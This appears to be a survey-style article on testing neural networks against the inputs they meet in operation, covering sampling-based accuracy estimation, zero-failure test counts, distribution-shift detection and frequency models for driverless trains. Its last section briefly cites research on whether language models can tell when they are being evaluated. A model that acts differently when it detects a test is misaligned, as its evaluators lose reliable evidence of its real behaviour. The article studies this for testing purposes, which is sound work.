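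From each seed, a genetic algorithm repeatedly alters a population of slightly changed images and keeps those that score best. It alternates between two scoring methods to find an image that causes an error but remains similar to the seed. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. It keeps each image within a distance of the seed where the correct answer should stay the same. Huang and colleagues found that tools that search only a latent space can exceed this distance, so the altered image may belong to a different class.

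In their experiments, HDA's seeds were more probable and less robust than those of competing methods, and its adversarial examples were closer to the originals. Retraining on HDA's examples also raised the network's overall robustness more. The retraining comparison favours HDA because the researchers weighted each region's robustness by its density, and HDA takes its seeds from dense regions. In practice, they also measured robustness as accuracy under attack rather than as the operational failure rate.

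Similarity to a seed is also an imperfect sign of naturalness. One of the measures that Huang and colleagues describe is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the pixels change less:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}}}$$

MSE is the average squared change in a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. Random noise that shifts every pixel up or down by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30. Brightening the whole picture by 40 levels gives a much worse PSNR of 16, although cameras are far more likely to record a change in light than that pattern of noise.

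### Labelling a few of the inputs from operation

If a team has a log of real inputs that is a fair sample of operation, it can give each of the log's N inputs a probability of 1/N instead of estimating densities. The labels, however, can be hard to get. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a hospital that wants to know whether a network trained abroad works on its own patients' scans. The scans are easy to collect, but labeling them correctly may require a biopsy.

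The simplest method is to label a random sample. With 200 labels and a true failure rate of 1.9%, the standard error is almost a full percentage point, so the result is too vague to be of much use. Li and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by *conditioning*, which relates each result z (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) to some known property Z of the input:

$$\text{Var}(z) = E[\text{Var}(z \mid Z)] + \text{Var}(E[z \mid Z])$$

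The first term is the variation among inputs with the same value of Z, and the second is the variation between groups with different values. Testing each group in proportion to how often it occurs in operation removes the second term. In the day and night example, the total variance of 0.0186 consists of 0.0179 within the groups and 0.0007 between them, so fixing the proportions of day and night images would save only about 4% of the labels. Grouping by a property that nearly determines whether the network errs would save more.

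One way to choose which inputs to label is by the network's own confidence. Li and colleagues took 20% of their labels from the most confident 80% of inputs and the rest from the less confident ones, then weighted the results. On ordinary MNIST digits, the variance of the estimate was 20% to 38% of the variance with a random sample. They then retrained the network with pairs of labels swapped, so that it confused 8s with 0s, for example. The variance rose to about three times that of a random sample, because the network now gave wrong answers with high confidence. Sampling by confidence therefore fails when the network doesn't suit its operating conditions, which is what the hospital is worried about.

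Their preferred method, *cross-entropy sampling* (CES), uses the activations in the last hidden layer. It divides each neuron's range into 20 sections and picks inputs so that the sample's activations fall in each section in about the same proportion as the whole log's. It starts with 30 random inputs, then repeatedly tries 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's proportions closest to the log's. Across 16 experiments with digits, road images and ImageNet photographs, its variance was 38% to 71% of random sampling's. A tester would therefore need about half as many labels for the same precision, although the reduction was only about 30% for a digit network that was almost 99% accurate.

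Li and colleagues also showed how CES relates to coverage. If CES matched a distribution in which every combination of sections was equally common, instead of the distribution in the log, it would spread the sample as evenly as possible and so, in effect, maximise coverage. The calculations are similar, but only matching the log takes account of how often inputs occur.

### Searching for errors and then correcting the estimate

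A representative sample of an accurate network's inputs reveals few errors for engineers to learn from. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduces DeepEST, a method that selects inputs likely to cause errors and then corrects the accuracy estimate for that selection. It chooses each new input partly at random and partly by following signs of likely error, such as low confidence or high surprise, from the inputs it has already selected.

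The correction divides each error by the probability of choosing that input, which is importance weighting again. The basic form for n labels from a log of N inputs is:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{z_j}{\pi_j}$$

π_j is the chance of picking input j on each draw. With 200 labels from a log of 10,000 inputs, an error on an input with the average chance of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate. An error on an input ten times as likely to be picked adds only 0.05 points.

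With 200 labels on a LeNet-5 digit network, the version of DeepEST guided by confidence found an average of 65 of the 132 errors in the whole log, compared with 2.8 for random sampling and 2.0 for CES. On a network for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which is wrong far more often, it found 131, compared with 57 for random sampling and 56 for CES. The precision of the estimates was broadly similar across methods. A version of DeepEST that combines confidence with surprise gave the most precise estimates in three of five cases. Random sampling was the most precise in one case and never the least precise.

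When a network is very accurate, a small random sample may contain no errors, which makes the estimated accuracy 100%. This happened in 18 of 30 samples when Guerriero and colleagues tested a digit-recognition network that errs on 0.95% of images, about as often as one would expect with 50 labels per sample.

The same team later compared eight sampling methods. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, ran them on 11 networks with 50 to 800 labels, 33,000 runs in total. With 200 labels and confidence as the guide, the methods found these average numbers of errors:

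| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Stratified sampling (groups with similar confidence) | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Probability in proportion to lack of confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Most methods estimated accuracy about equally well. DeepEST and a two-stage method that picks a group and then an input within it did worst. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, and plain random sampling was in 12. CES and DeepEST never were. Sampling in proportion to lack of confidence was one of the best compromises between finding errors and estimating accuracy.

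The two-stage method failed because of large weights. If the network is 99.9% confident in a wrong answer and its average confidence is 90%, simple sampling by lack of confidence gives that input a hundredth of the average chance of selection. If the input were selected as one of 200 to label, that one error would add 50 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The method is right on average because it seldom picks such an input, but a team that tests once gets only one estimate. Some of the two-stage estimates were better with 50 labels than with 800, which suggests that they had not stabilized.

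### A comparison that left out the weights

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of selecting tests on images, film reviews and Android apps, including data that differed from the training data. Random selection gave the most accurate estimates for classifiers, with an average error of 1.97 percentage points. The average error was 2.19 points when selecting for geometric diversity, 22.68 with DeepEST, and 73.07 when choosing the inputs with the highest distance-based surprise.

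Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy directly from the inputs DeepEST selected, apparently without its correction, so these figures don't show that DeepEST estimates accuracy badly. For the digit network LeNet-5, which is 98.7% accurate, DeepEST's samples contained an average of 35 errors in 125 images, or 28%. That is about 26.5 points above the true failure rate of 1.3%, close to the 26.35 points in the published result. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor estimates to DeepEST selecting more inputs that cause errors, but DeepEST's weights exist to correct for this.

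The comparison omits the weights that some methods need, so it is fairer to CES, which uses a plain average. CES had an average error of 5.1 points over all 30 settings, compared with 1.9 for random selection. This contradicts the earlier finding that CES halves the number of labels needed. The study repeated random methods only three times, and implementation details may differ, but together with DeepSample it gives little reason to prefer CES. Random selection also did as well as or better than choosing diverse inputs, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for estimating accuracy. It took 0.06 seconds per dataset on average, while geometric diversity took over two minutes.

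Researchers are applying similar ideas to language models under the name *active testing*. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) builds on a 2021 method that uses a surrogate model to choose which inputs to label and then corrects for the choice. The image methods assume that the tested model can be run on the whole pool of inputs, which is a barrier for large language models because each run takes so much computation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that earlier methods suit classification, whereas people mostly use these models to generate text.

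### How many tests without a failure?

If a network passes every test, all of these methods estimate its failure rate as zero. A tester then needs an upper bound on the rate. Suppose the tests are independent random inputs from operation and the true failure rate is λ. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is:

$$(1 - \lambda)^n$$

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 tests is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. A team whose network passes about 3,000 such tests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number grows in proportion to the claim:

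| Failure rate the team wants to rule out | Tests without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

These numbers are a minimum. If the team plans to allow one failure, it needs about 4,740 tests for the 1 in 1,000 claim. A good network can also fail the stricter test, which allows no failures, by chance. One that errs on only 1 in 10,000 inputs, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tests. If the team then retrains the network to fix the failure, the retrained network needs new tests.

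The inputs also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 3,000 in 100 seconds. Those images might all show the same stretch of road, so they support a much weaker claim than 3,000 images from separate journeys.

Even when a network passes every test, the choice of tests affects how high its true failure rate could be. If 90% of operational inputs are day images and the network passes 500 day and 500 night tests, its failure rate by day could still be up to 0.6% at 95% confidence, which would add 0.54 percentage points to the overall rate. Passing 1,000 tests drawn at random from operational inputs would limit the overall rate to 0.30%. About 556 random tests without a failure would give the same 0.54% limit as the even split, fewer than the 610 that the effective sample size suggests.

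The formula doesn't include coverage. At the settings Dola and colleagues mostly used for latent coverage, 3,000 random digits would cover at most about 31% of the combinations on average, yet passing them all would support the 1 in 1,000 claim for a network. CIT4DNN's digits cover every combination in the common region, but they aren't a random sample from operation, so passing them all would not support the same claim.

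## What if the training data differ from the inputs met in operation?

Most of the methods so far define a normal input by the training data. Surprise adequacy compares an input's activations with those of training images, and IDC and CIT4DNN divide a latent space that a VAE learned from those images. Bensalem and colleagues note that testers use generative models such as VAEs and GANs to approximate the distribution of the training data. Such a model does not show whether customers' inputs follow the same distribution.

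Suppose a company trains a road-camera network, and a VAE for testing it, on images from southern Spain, then sells the system in Norway, where 20% of the images show snow. The test set contains no snow, but its latent coverage is 100% because it includes every three-way combination in the VAE's latent space. If the network errs on 1% of clear images and 15% of snowy ones, its operational failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%, while the test set gives an estimate of about 1%. Adding snowy images would not raise the coverage score, and IDC's validity filter would probably reject them anyway.

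*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three ways data can change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when snow falls. In *label shift*, the right answers occur in new proportions, as when there are more lorries on the road but they look the same as before. In *concept drift*, the right answer for the same input changes, as when a regulator gives a road sign a new meaning. Comparing inputs can reveal the snow and usually the extra lorries, but a team needs new labels to notice that a sign's meaning has changed.

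### Comparing the test set with a log

If a team has a log of operational inputs, it can train a classifier to tell them apart from the test set. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of test inputs and logged inputs, and label each one with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
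4. Measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside.
5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be by chance.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the classifier does no better than chance on average, so its accuracy on n inputs varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

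The test set with equal numbers of day and night images would fail this check against a log in which 90% of the images show daylight. A classifier that labels every day image as logged and every night image as a test image would correctly label 90% of the logged images and 50% of the test images, so its accuracy would be 70% on equal numbers of each.

The classifier also gives importance weights. With samples of equal size, the probability that a day image comes from the log is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, so the odds are 1.8 to 1. For a night image, the odds are 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. These odds equal the weights from the previous section, but the tester doesn't have to define day and night or know how common they are. If the samples differ in size, the tester multiplies the odds by a known constant, according to *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019). The constant is the number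 of tests divided by the number of logged inputs. Real classifiers only estimate these odds, and an overconfident one produces extreme weights.

Weighting can't fix the Norwegian example, because the test set has no snowy images to weight. But the tester can still use the classifier to find what is missing. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) rank inputs by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the new data, which would put the snowy images at the top. They suggest labelling the top-ranked inputs and measuring the network's accuracy on them to find out whether the change does harm.

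If a classifier fails to separate the samples, that is weak evidence that they match. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, a check on 1,000 inputs detects the difference only about 35% of the time, and a check on 10,000 detects it 99% of the time. But with a very large log, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues point out that data shift constantly in practice and many of the changes are harmless.

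Older two-sample tests work without training a classifier, but the common ones handle only one number per input. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of the two samples that fall below each value and takes the largest gap. If 30% of test images but 55% of logged images have a brightness below 0.4, and the gap is no bigger at any other brightness, the statistic is 0.25. To use such tests on images, Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a few numbers. They simulated changes such as added noise and missing classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the most sensitive method was to test the output scores of a classifier already trained on the task.

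Comparing the distributions of output scores is convenient because the network under test already produces them. However, the test can miss any change that leaves the scores' distribution the same, including one in which the network is wrong but gives each answer as often as usual and with its usual confidence. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist but think they are very unlikely unless someone constructs them deliberately.

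These tests also assume that the inputs are independent, but consecutive camera images are not. If a tester shuffles the images from 20 journeys before splitting them, nearly identical images end up in both the classifier's training data and its held-out data. The classifier can then recognise the journeys, and its accuracy rises above 50% even if the log and the tests come from the same distribution. Keeping all the images from a journey on the same side of the split prevents this.

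Teams can repeat the comparison while the system is in use. In experiments on satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that two monitoring tools generally detected changes more often when each check used more images. But larger batches take longer to collect, and a system that receives 100 images a day needs ten days to gather 1,000.

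A runtime monitor, which checks each input as it arrives, avoids that delay. Bensalem and colleagues describe a monitor that groups the network's past decisions into regions of its feature space where the network was mostly right or mostly wrong. It rejects inputs that fall in the bad regions and can send unfamiliar ones back to the engineers as training material. Such a monitor would detect the first snowy image but not a rise in night images from 10% to 20% of the total, because each night image is familiar on its own.

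### Estimating how much of operation is still unseen

Even a large log leaves out some conditions. The Good–Turing rule estimates their total probability from the inputs that the log contains only once. The tester divides the input space into cells, counts the cells that contain exactly one logged input, f₁, and divides by the number of logged inputs, n:

$$\text{probability that the next input falls in a new cell} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

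If 120 of 10,000 logged inputs are each the only one in their cell, the next input has about a 1.2% chance of falling in a cell that contains no logged inputs.

This is because, if a logged input had arrived last, it would have fallen in a new cell exactly when no other logged input shared its cell. That is true of 120 of the 10,000 inputs, so 1.2% of them would have been new if they had arrived last.

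I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), it came out of their wartime work on breaking the Enigma cipher. It needs no assumption about how many cells exist or how common each one is. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/n, which for 10,000 inputs means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. With only 120 such cells the error is probably much smaller, since chance would change that count by about 11 from one log to another, which changes the estimate by about 0.1 points.

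The estimate is slightly too high on average, because it describes a log with one input fewer. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, therefore recommend it as a cautious upper bound for deciding when to release software. But in their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples of 25 reports and 43% of samples of 50. A team that needs a reliable bound should add a margin for sampling error.

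The rule also requires the log to be a random sample of future inputs. This fails in several ways:

- **Repeated images.** A bank of fog that lasts two seconds produces 60 images at 30 a second. The fog cell then doesn't count as seen once, although the car met fog only once, and the estimate comes out too low. Keeping one random image per journey solves this but shrinks the log.
- **Seasons.** A log from July gives no information about how much of January is new.
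- **The wrong source.** Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that other researchers have applied the rule to fuzzers, programs that feed software automatically generated inputs. The result is then the chance that the fuzzer finds something new, not the chance that a user does. The same would apply to images from CIT4DNN.

The estimate also depends on the size of the cells. If the only cells are "day" and "night", a log of 10,000 images will almost certainly have no cell with a single image, so the estimate is zero. If the cells are so small that every image has its own, the estimate is 100%.

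Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) met this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass* when they applied the idea to machine learning. They wanted to know what share of inputs in operation falls in cells with too few examples, for instance fewer than five. One of their datasets came from motion sensors that two people wore during 14 activities. Dividing the activities by the sensor's tilt raised the number of occupied cells to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share in thinly covered cells rose each time, and it reached about 95% with still finer cells.

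They found about 95% again when they grouped 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, and concluded that the method reveals a general problem. The similar figures are weak evidence of a general problem, because the researchers chose how finely to divide both datasets, and 275 admissions can't include five examples each of many diagnosis codes. Their calculation also assigns unseen cells a probability of zero, a problem the Good–Turing rule was designed to solve.

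A tester may not need the rule. If the engineers assembled the test set without looking at the log, the share of logged inputs in cells with no test is a fair estimate of the share of future inputs that will fall in untested cells. If 300 of 10,000 logged inputs fall in such cells, about 3% of future inputs will too, including those in cells that the log hasn't reached. But if the tester then adds a test for every cell in the log, the number of logged inputs in untested cells drops to zero, and the Good–Turing estimate of 1.2% is the better figure.

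The share of inputs that fall outside the tested cells limits how far the overall failure rate can exceed the rate measured in testing. If the network errs on 1% of inputs in the tested cells, and 1.2% of inputs fall elsewhere, the overall failure rate is at most 0.988 × 1% + 1.2%, or about 2.2%, even if the network fails on every input outside those cells.

### Writing the distribution down

A system that nobody has used yet has no log, so Wiesbrock proposes writing down the operational distribution as a *probabilistically extended ontology* (PEON). An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties. For a driverless train, these include the track, signals, crossing roads and weather. A PEON also records how often each property takes each value.

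This is difficult because properties depend on one another. A Bayesian network is a standard way to express these dependencies, and it stores a table of probabilities for every combination of causes. If temperature has five classes and depends on four seasons and four times of day, the table has 80 entries, and splitting one class means revising many of them. In a PEON, the modeller supplies only the *marginal* frequencies, meaning the overall frequencies of each property by itself, and a rule for how the properties depend on one another. In this example, that means 13 numbers and a rule for how temperature depends on the season and the time of day. An algorithm then calculates the full table.

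Some rules forbid combinations. Suppose it is warm 60% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, warm snowy weather would occur 3% of the time. The rule "no snow when it is warm" sets this to zero, and the algorithm moves the probability elsewhere without changing the two marginals:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Cold | 5% | 35% | 40% |
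| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

Other rules describe a tendency. High-speed lines have straighter track than urban ones, so the modeller can mark the dependence between line type and curvature as "linear". The algorithm uses optimal transport to look for the joint distribution that follows this rule as closely as the marginals allow. For example, if 30% of track sections are on urban lines and 40% of sections are sharply curved, every urban section becomes sharply curved, and the remaining sharply curved sections, 10% of the total, are on other lines. Real track is less regular, so the modeller can add noise. With maximum noise, the two properties become independent, and only 12% of sections are both urban and sharply curved.

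To generate a test, the program samples a type of line, then three to seven track sections, each with a class of length and curvature. It picks an exact value within each class and joins the sections into a track. It then adds weather, signals, a station, a wood and two roads with cars, and a simulator can turn the scene into images. Because the program samples scenes at their stated frequencies, the tester can estimate a failure rate directly from the results. A team that already has tests can instead sort them into the PEON's classes and give them importance weights.

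Wiesbrock also gives rules for when to stop testing. Suppose the network may fail on at most a share p₀ of inputs and the team expects its true failure rate to be p. A single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of s = √(p(1 − p)) at the expected rate and s₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) at the limit. The number of tests required is:

$$n \geq \left(\frac{z_\alpha\, s + z_\beta\, s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2$$

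Here α and β are the accepted risks of rejecting a good network and accepting a bad one, and z is the matching value from the normal distribution (1.645 for a risk of 5%). With a failure rate limit of 1%, an expected rate of 0.5% and both risks at 5%, the team needs about 3,130 tests. This is about ten times the 299 tests that would rule out a 1% failure rate if the network passed all of them, but a network with a true rate of 0.5% would pass all 299 only 22% of the time. For a limit of one in a million, the same calculation gives 31.5 million tests.

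Even a correct average failure rate may hide unequal treatment. In Wiesbrock's example, a train may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. A system that misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million roughly meets this limit on average, but it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. He proposes restricting the PEON to one group at a time and testing each group against the limit. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 300 million tests per group.

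### Who supplies the frequencies?

The train model combines measurements with assumptions:

| Part of the model | Source of the frequencies |
|---|---|
| Rain, fog, wind and temperature | Weather institutes and published tables |
| Types of line, curves and section lengths | Railway institutes |
| Left and right curves | Assumed equal, because trains run both ways |
| Number of sections, positions of signals and crossings, speeds | Assumed equally likely |
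| Dependencies and noise | The modeller's judgement |

Wiesbrock recommends that the customer agree to the finished model, which can then become part of the requirements. The agreed model defines what the system must cope with, but it isn't evidence of the inputs the system will meet. National weather statistics may also be wrong for a particular railway line. A mountain railway gets more snow than the German average, and a train that runs only by day meets less fog.

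How often conditions occur together matters as much as how often each one occurs. Suppose there is fog 4% of the time and darkness 50% of the time. Fog in the dark could then occur anywhere between 0% and 4% of the time. If the network fails on 30% of foggy night images, those images add between 0 and 1.2 percentage points to the failure rate, depending on a rule linking fog to darkness that the modeller may have chosen by judgement. Wiesbrock suggests checking such rules against data, for example by measuring correlations. Once the system is in use, the team can compare the model's frequencies with those in the log.

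He reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than combinatorial test sets, which ignore frequencies. A research project has used a simple PEON to produce simulated scenes for testing a railway object detector, but the method has not yet had a thorough trial on a real AI system. Simulation also adds a further gap between the test data and the inputs met in operation because, as Bensalem and colleagues warn, photo-realistic images may still differ from real ones.

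### Labelling new inputs after a shift

A team that has noticed a change in its inputs still needs to know how well its network now performs. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods for selecting inputs, using pools that included 17 that differed from the training data. In most of these 17, half the inputs were altered or came from another source. The researchers chose 50 to 200 inputs from each pool and used them to estimate the network's accuracy on the whole pool.

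The ranking of the methods hardly changed with the kind of shift, and random selection remained among the most accurate for classifiers. Choosing the inputs with the highest distance-based surprise found the most errors under every kind of shift. Under label shift, CES estimated accuracy best, with an average error of 1.06 points compared with 1.59 for random selection, but that result covers only three pools.

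The published figures also show what a team would lose by relying on its old test result:

| Pool | Accuracy on original tests | Accuracy on the pool | Error from reusing the old figure | Average error with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, half with adversarial changes | 98.7% | 50.1% | 48.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Android apps, half from another collection | 99.2% | 84.5% | 14.8 points | 2.5 points |
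| Film reviews, half corrupted | 87.6% | 75.0% | 12.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Android apps, including some from 2018 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Film reviews, 80% of them positive | 87.6% | 88.0% | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |

When the shift was harmful, a small random sample of new inputs gave a much better estimate than the old figure. In the last row its estimate was worse, because the change hardly affected the network and the small sample added random error. Random selection worked here because the researchers drew the sample from the shifted pool itself. Their results support labelling fresh inputs from operation, but they don't show that an old test set remains valid. The networks were also small, with at most 19 million weights.

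### Evaluation prompts and real use of language models

Researchers have begun to compare the prompts in language-model evaluations with those users write. AdvBench and HarmBench are two public collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a public chatbot site in 2023. By two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the user queries.

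This is good evidence that the benchmarks cover a narrow range of requests and don't represent ordinary use. But they were never meant to represent it, and varied user queries would have a low average similarity to almost any fixed set of prompts. It would be more useful to compare the benchmarks with requests from people who really try to misuse a model. The researchers make no claim about how similar the two are because they know of no large public collection of such requests, and they consider building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

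A classifier that separates evaluation prompts from logged ones may also be detecting their format, since many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions and few users do. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies whether models can tell when they are being tested, but its method can help check for this format effect. It rewrites suitable real user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations, as multiple-choice or structured word problems. If a classifier still separates the rewritten prompts from benchmark questions, format is less likely to be the reason. A tester could use the same control before concluding that an evaluation covers the wrong subjects.
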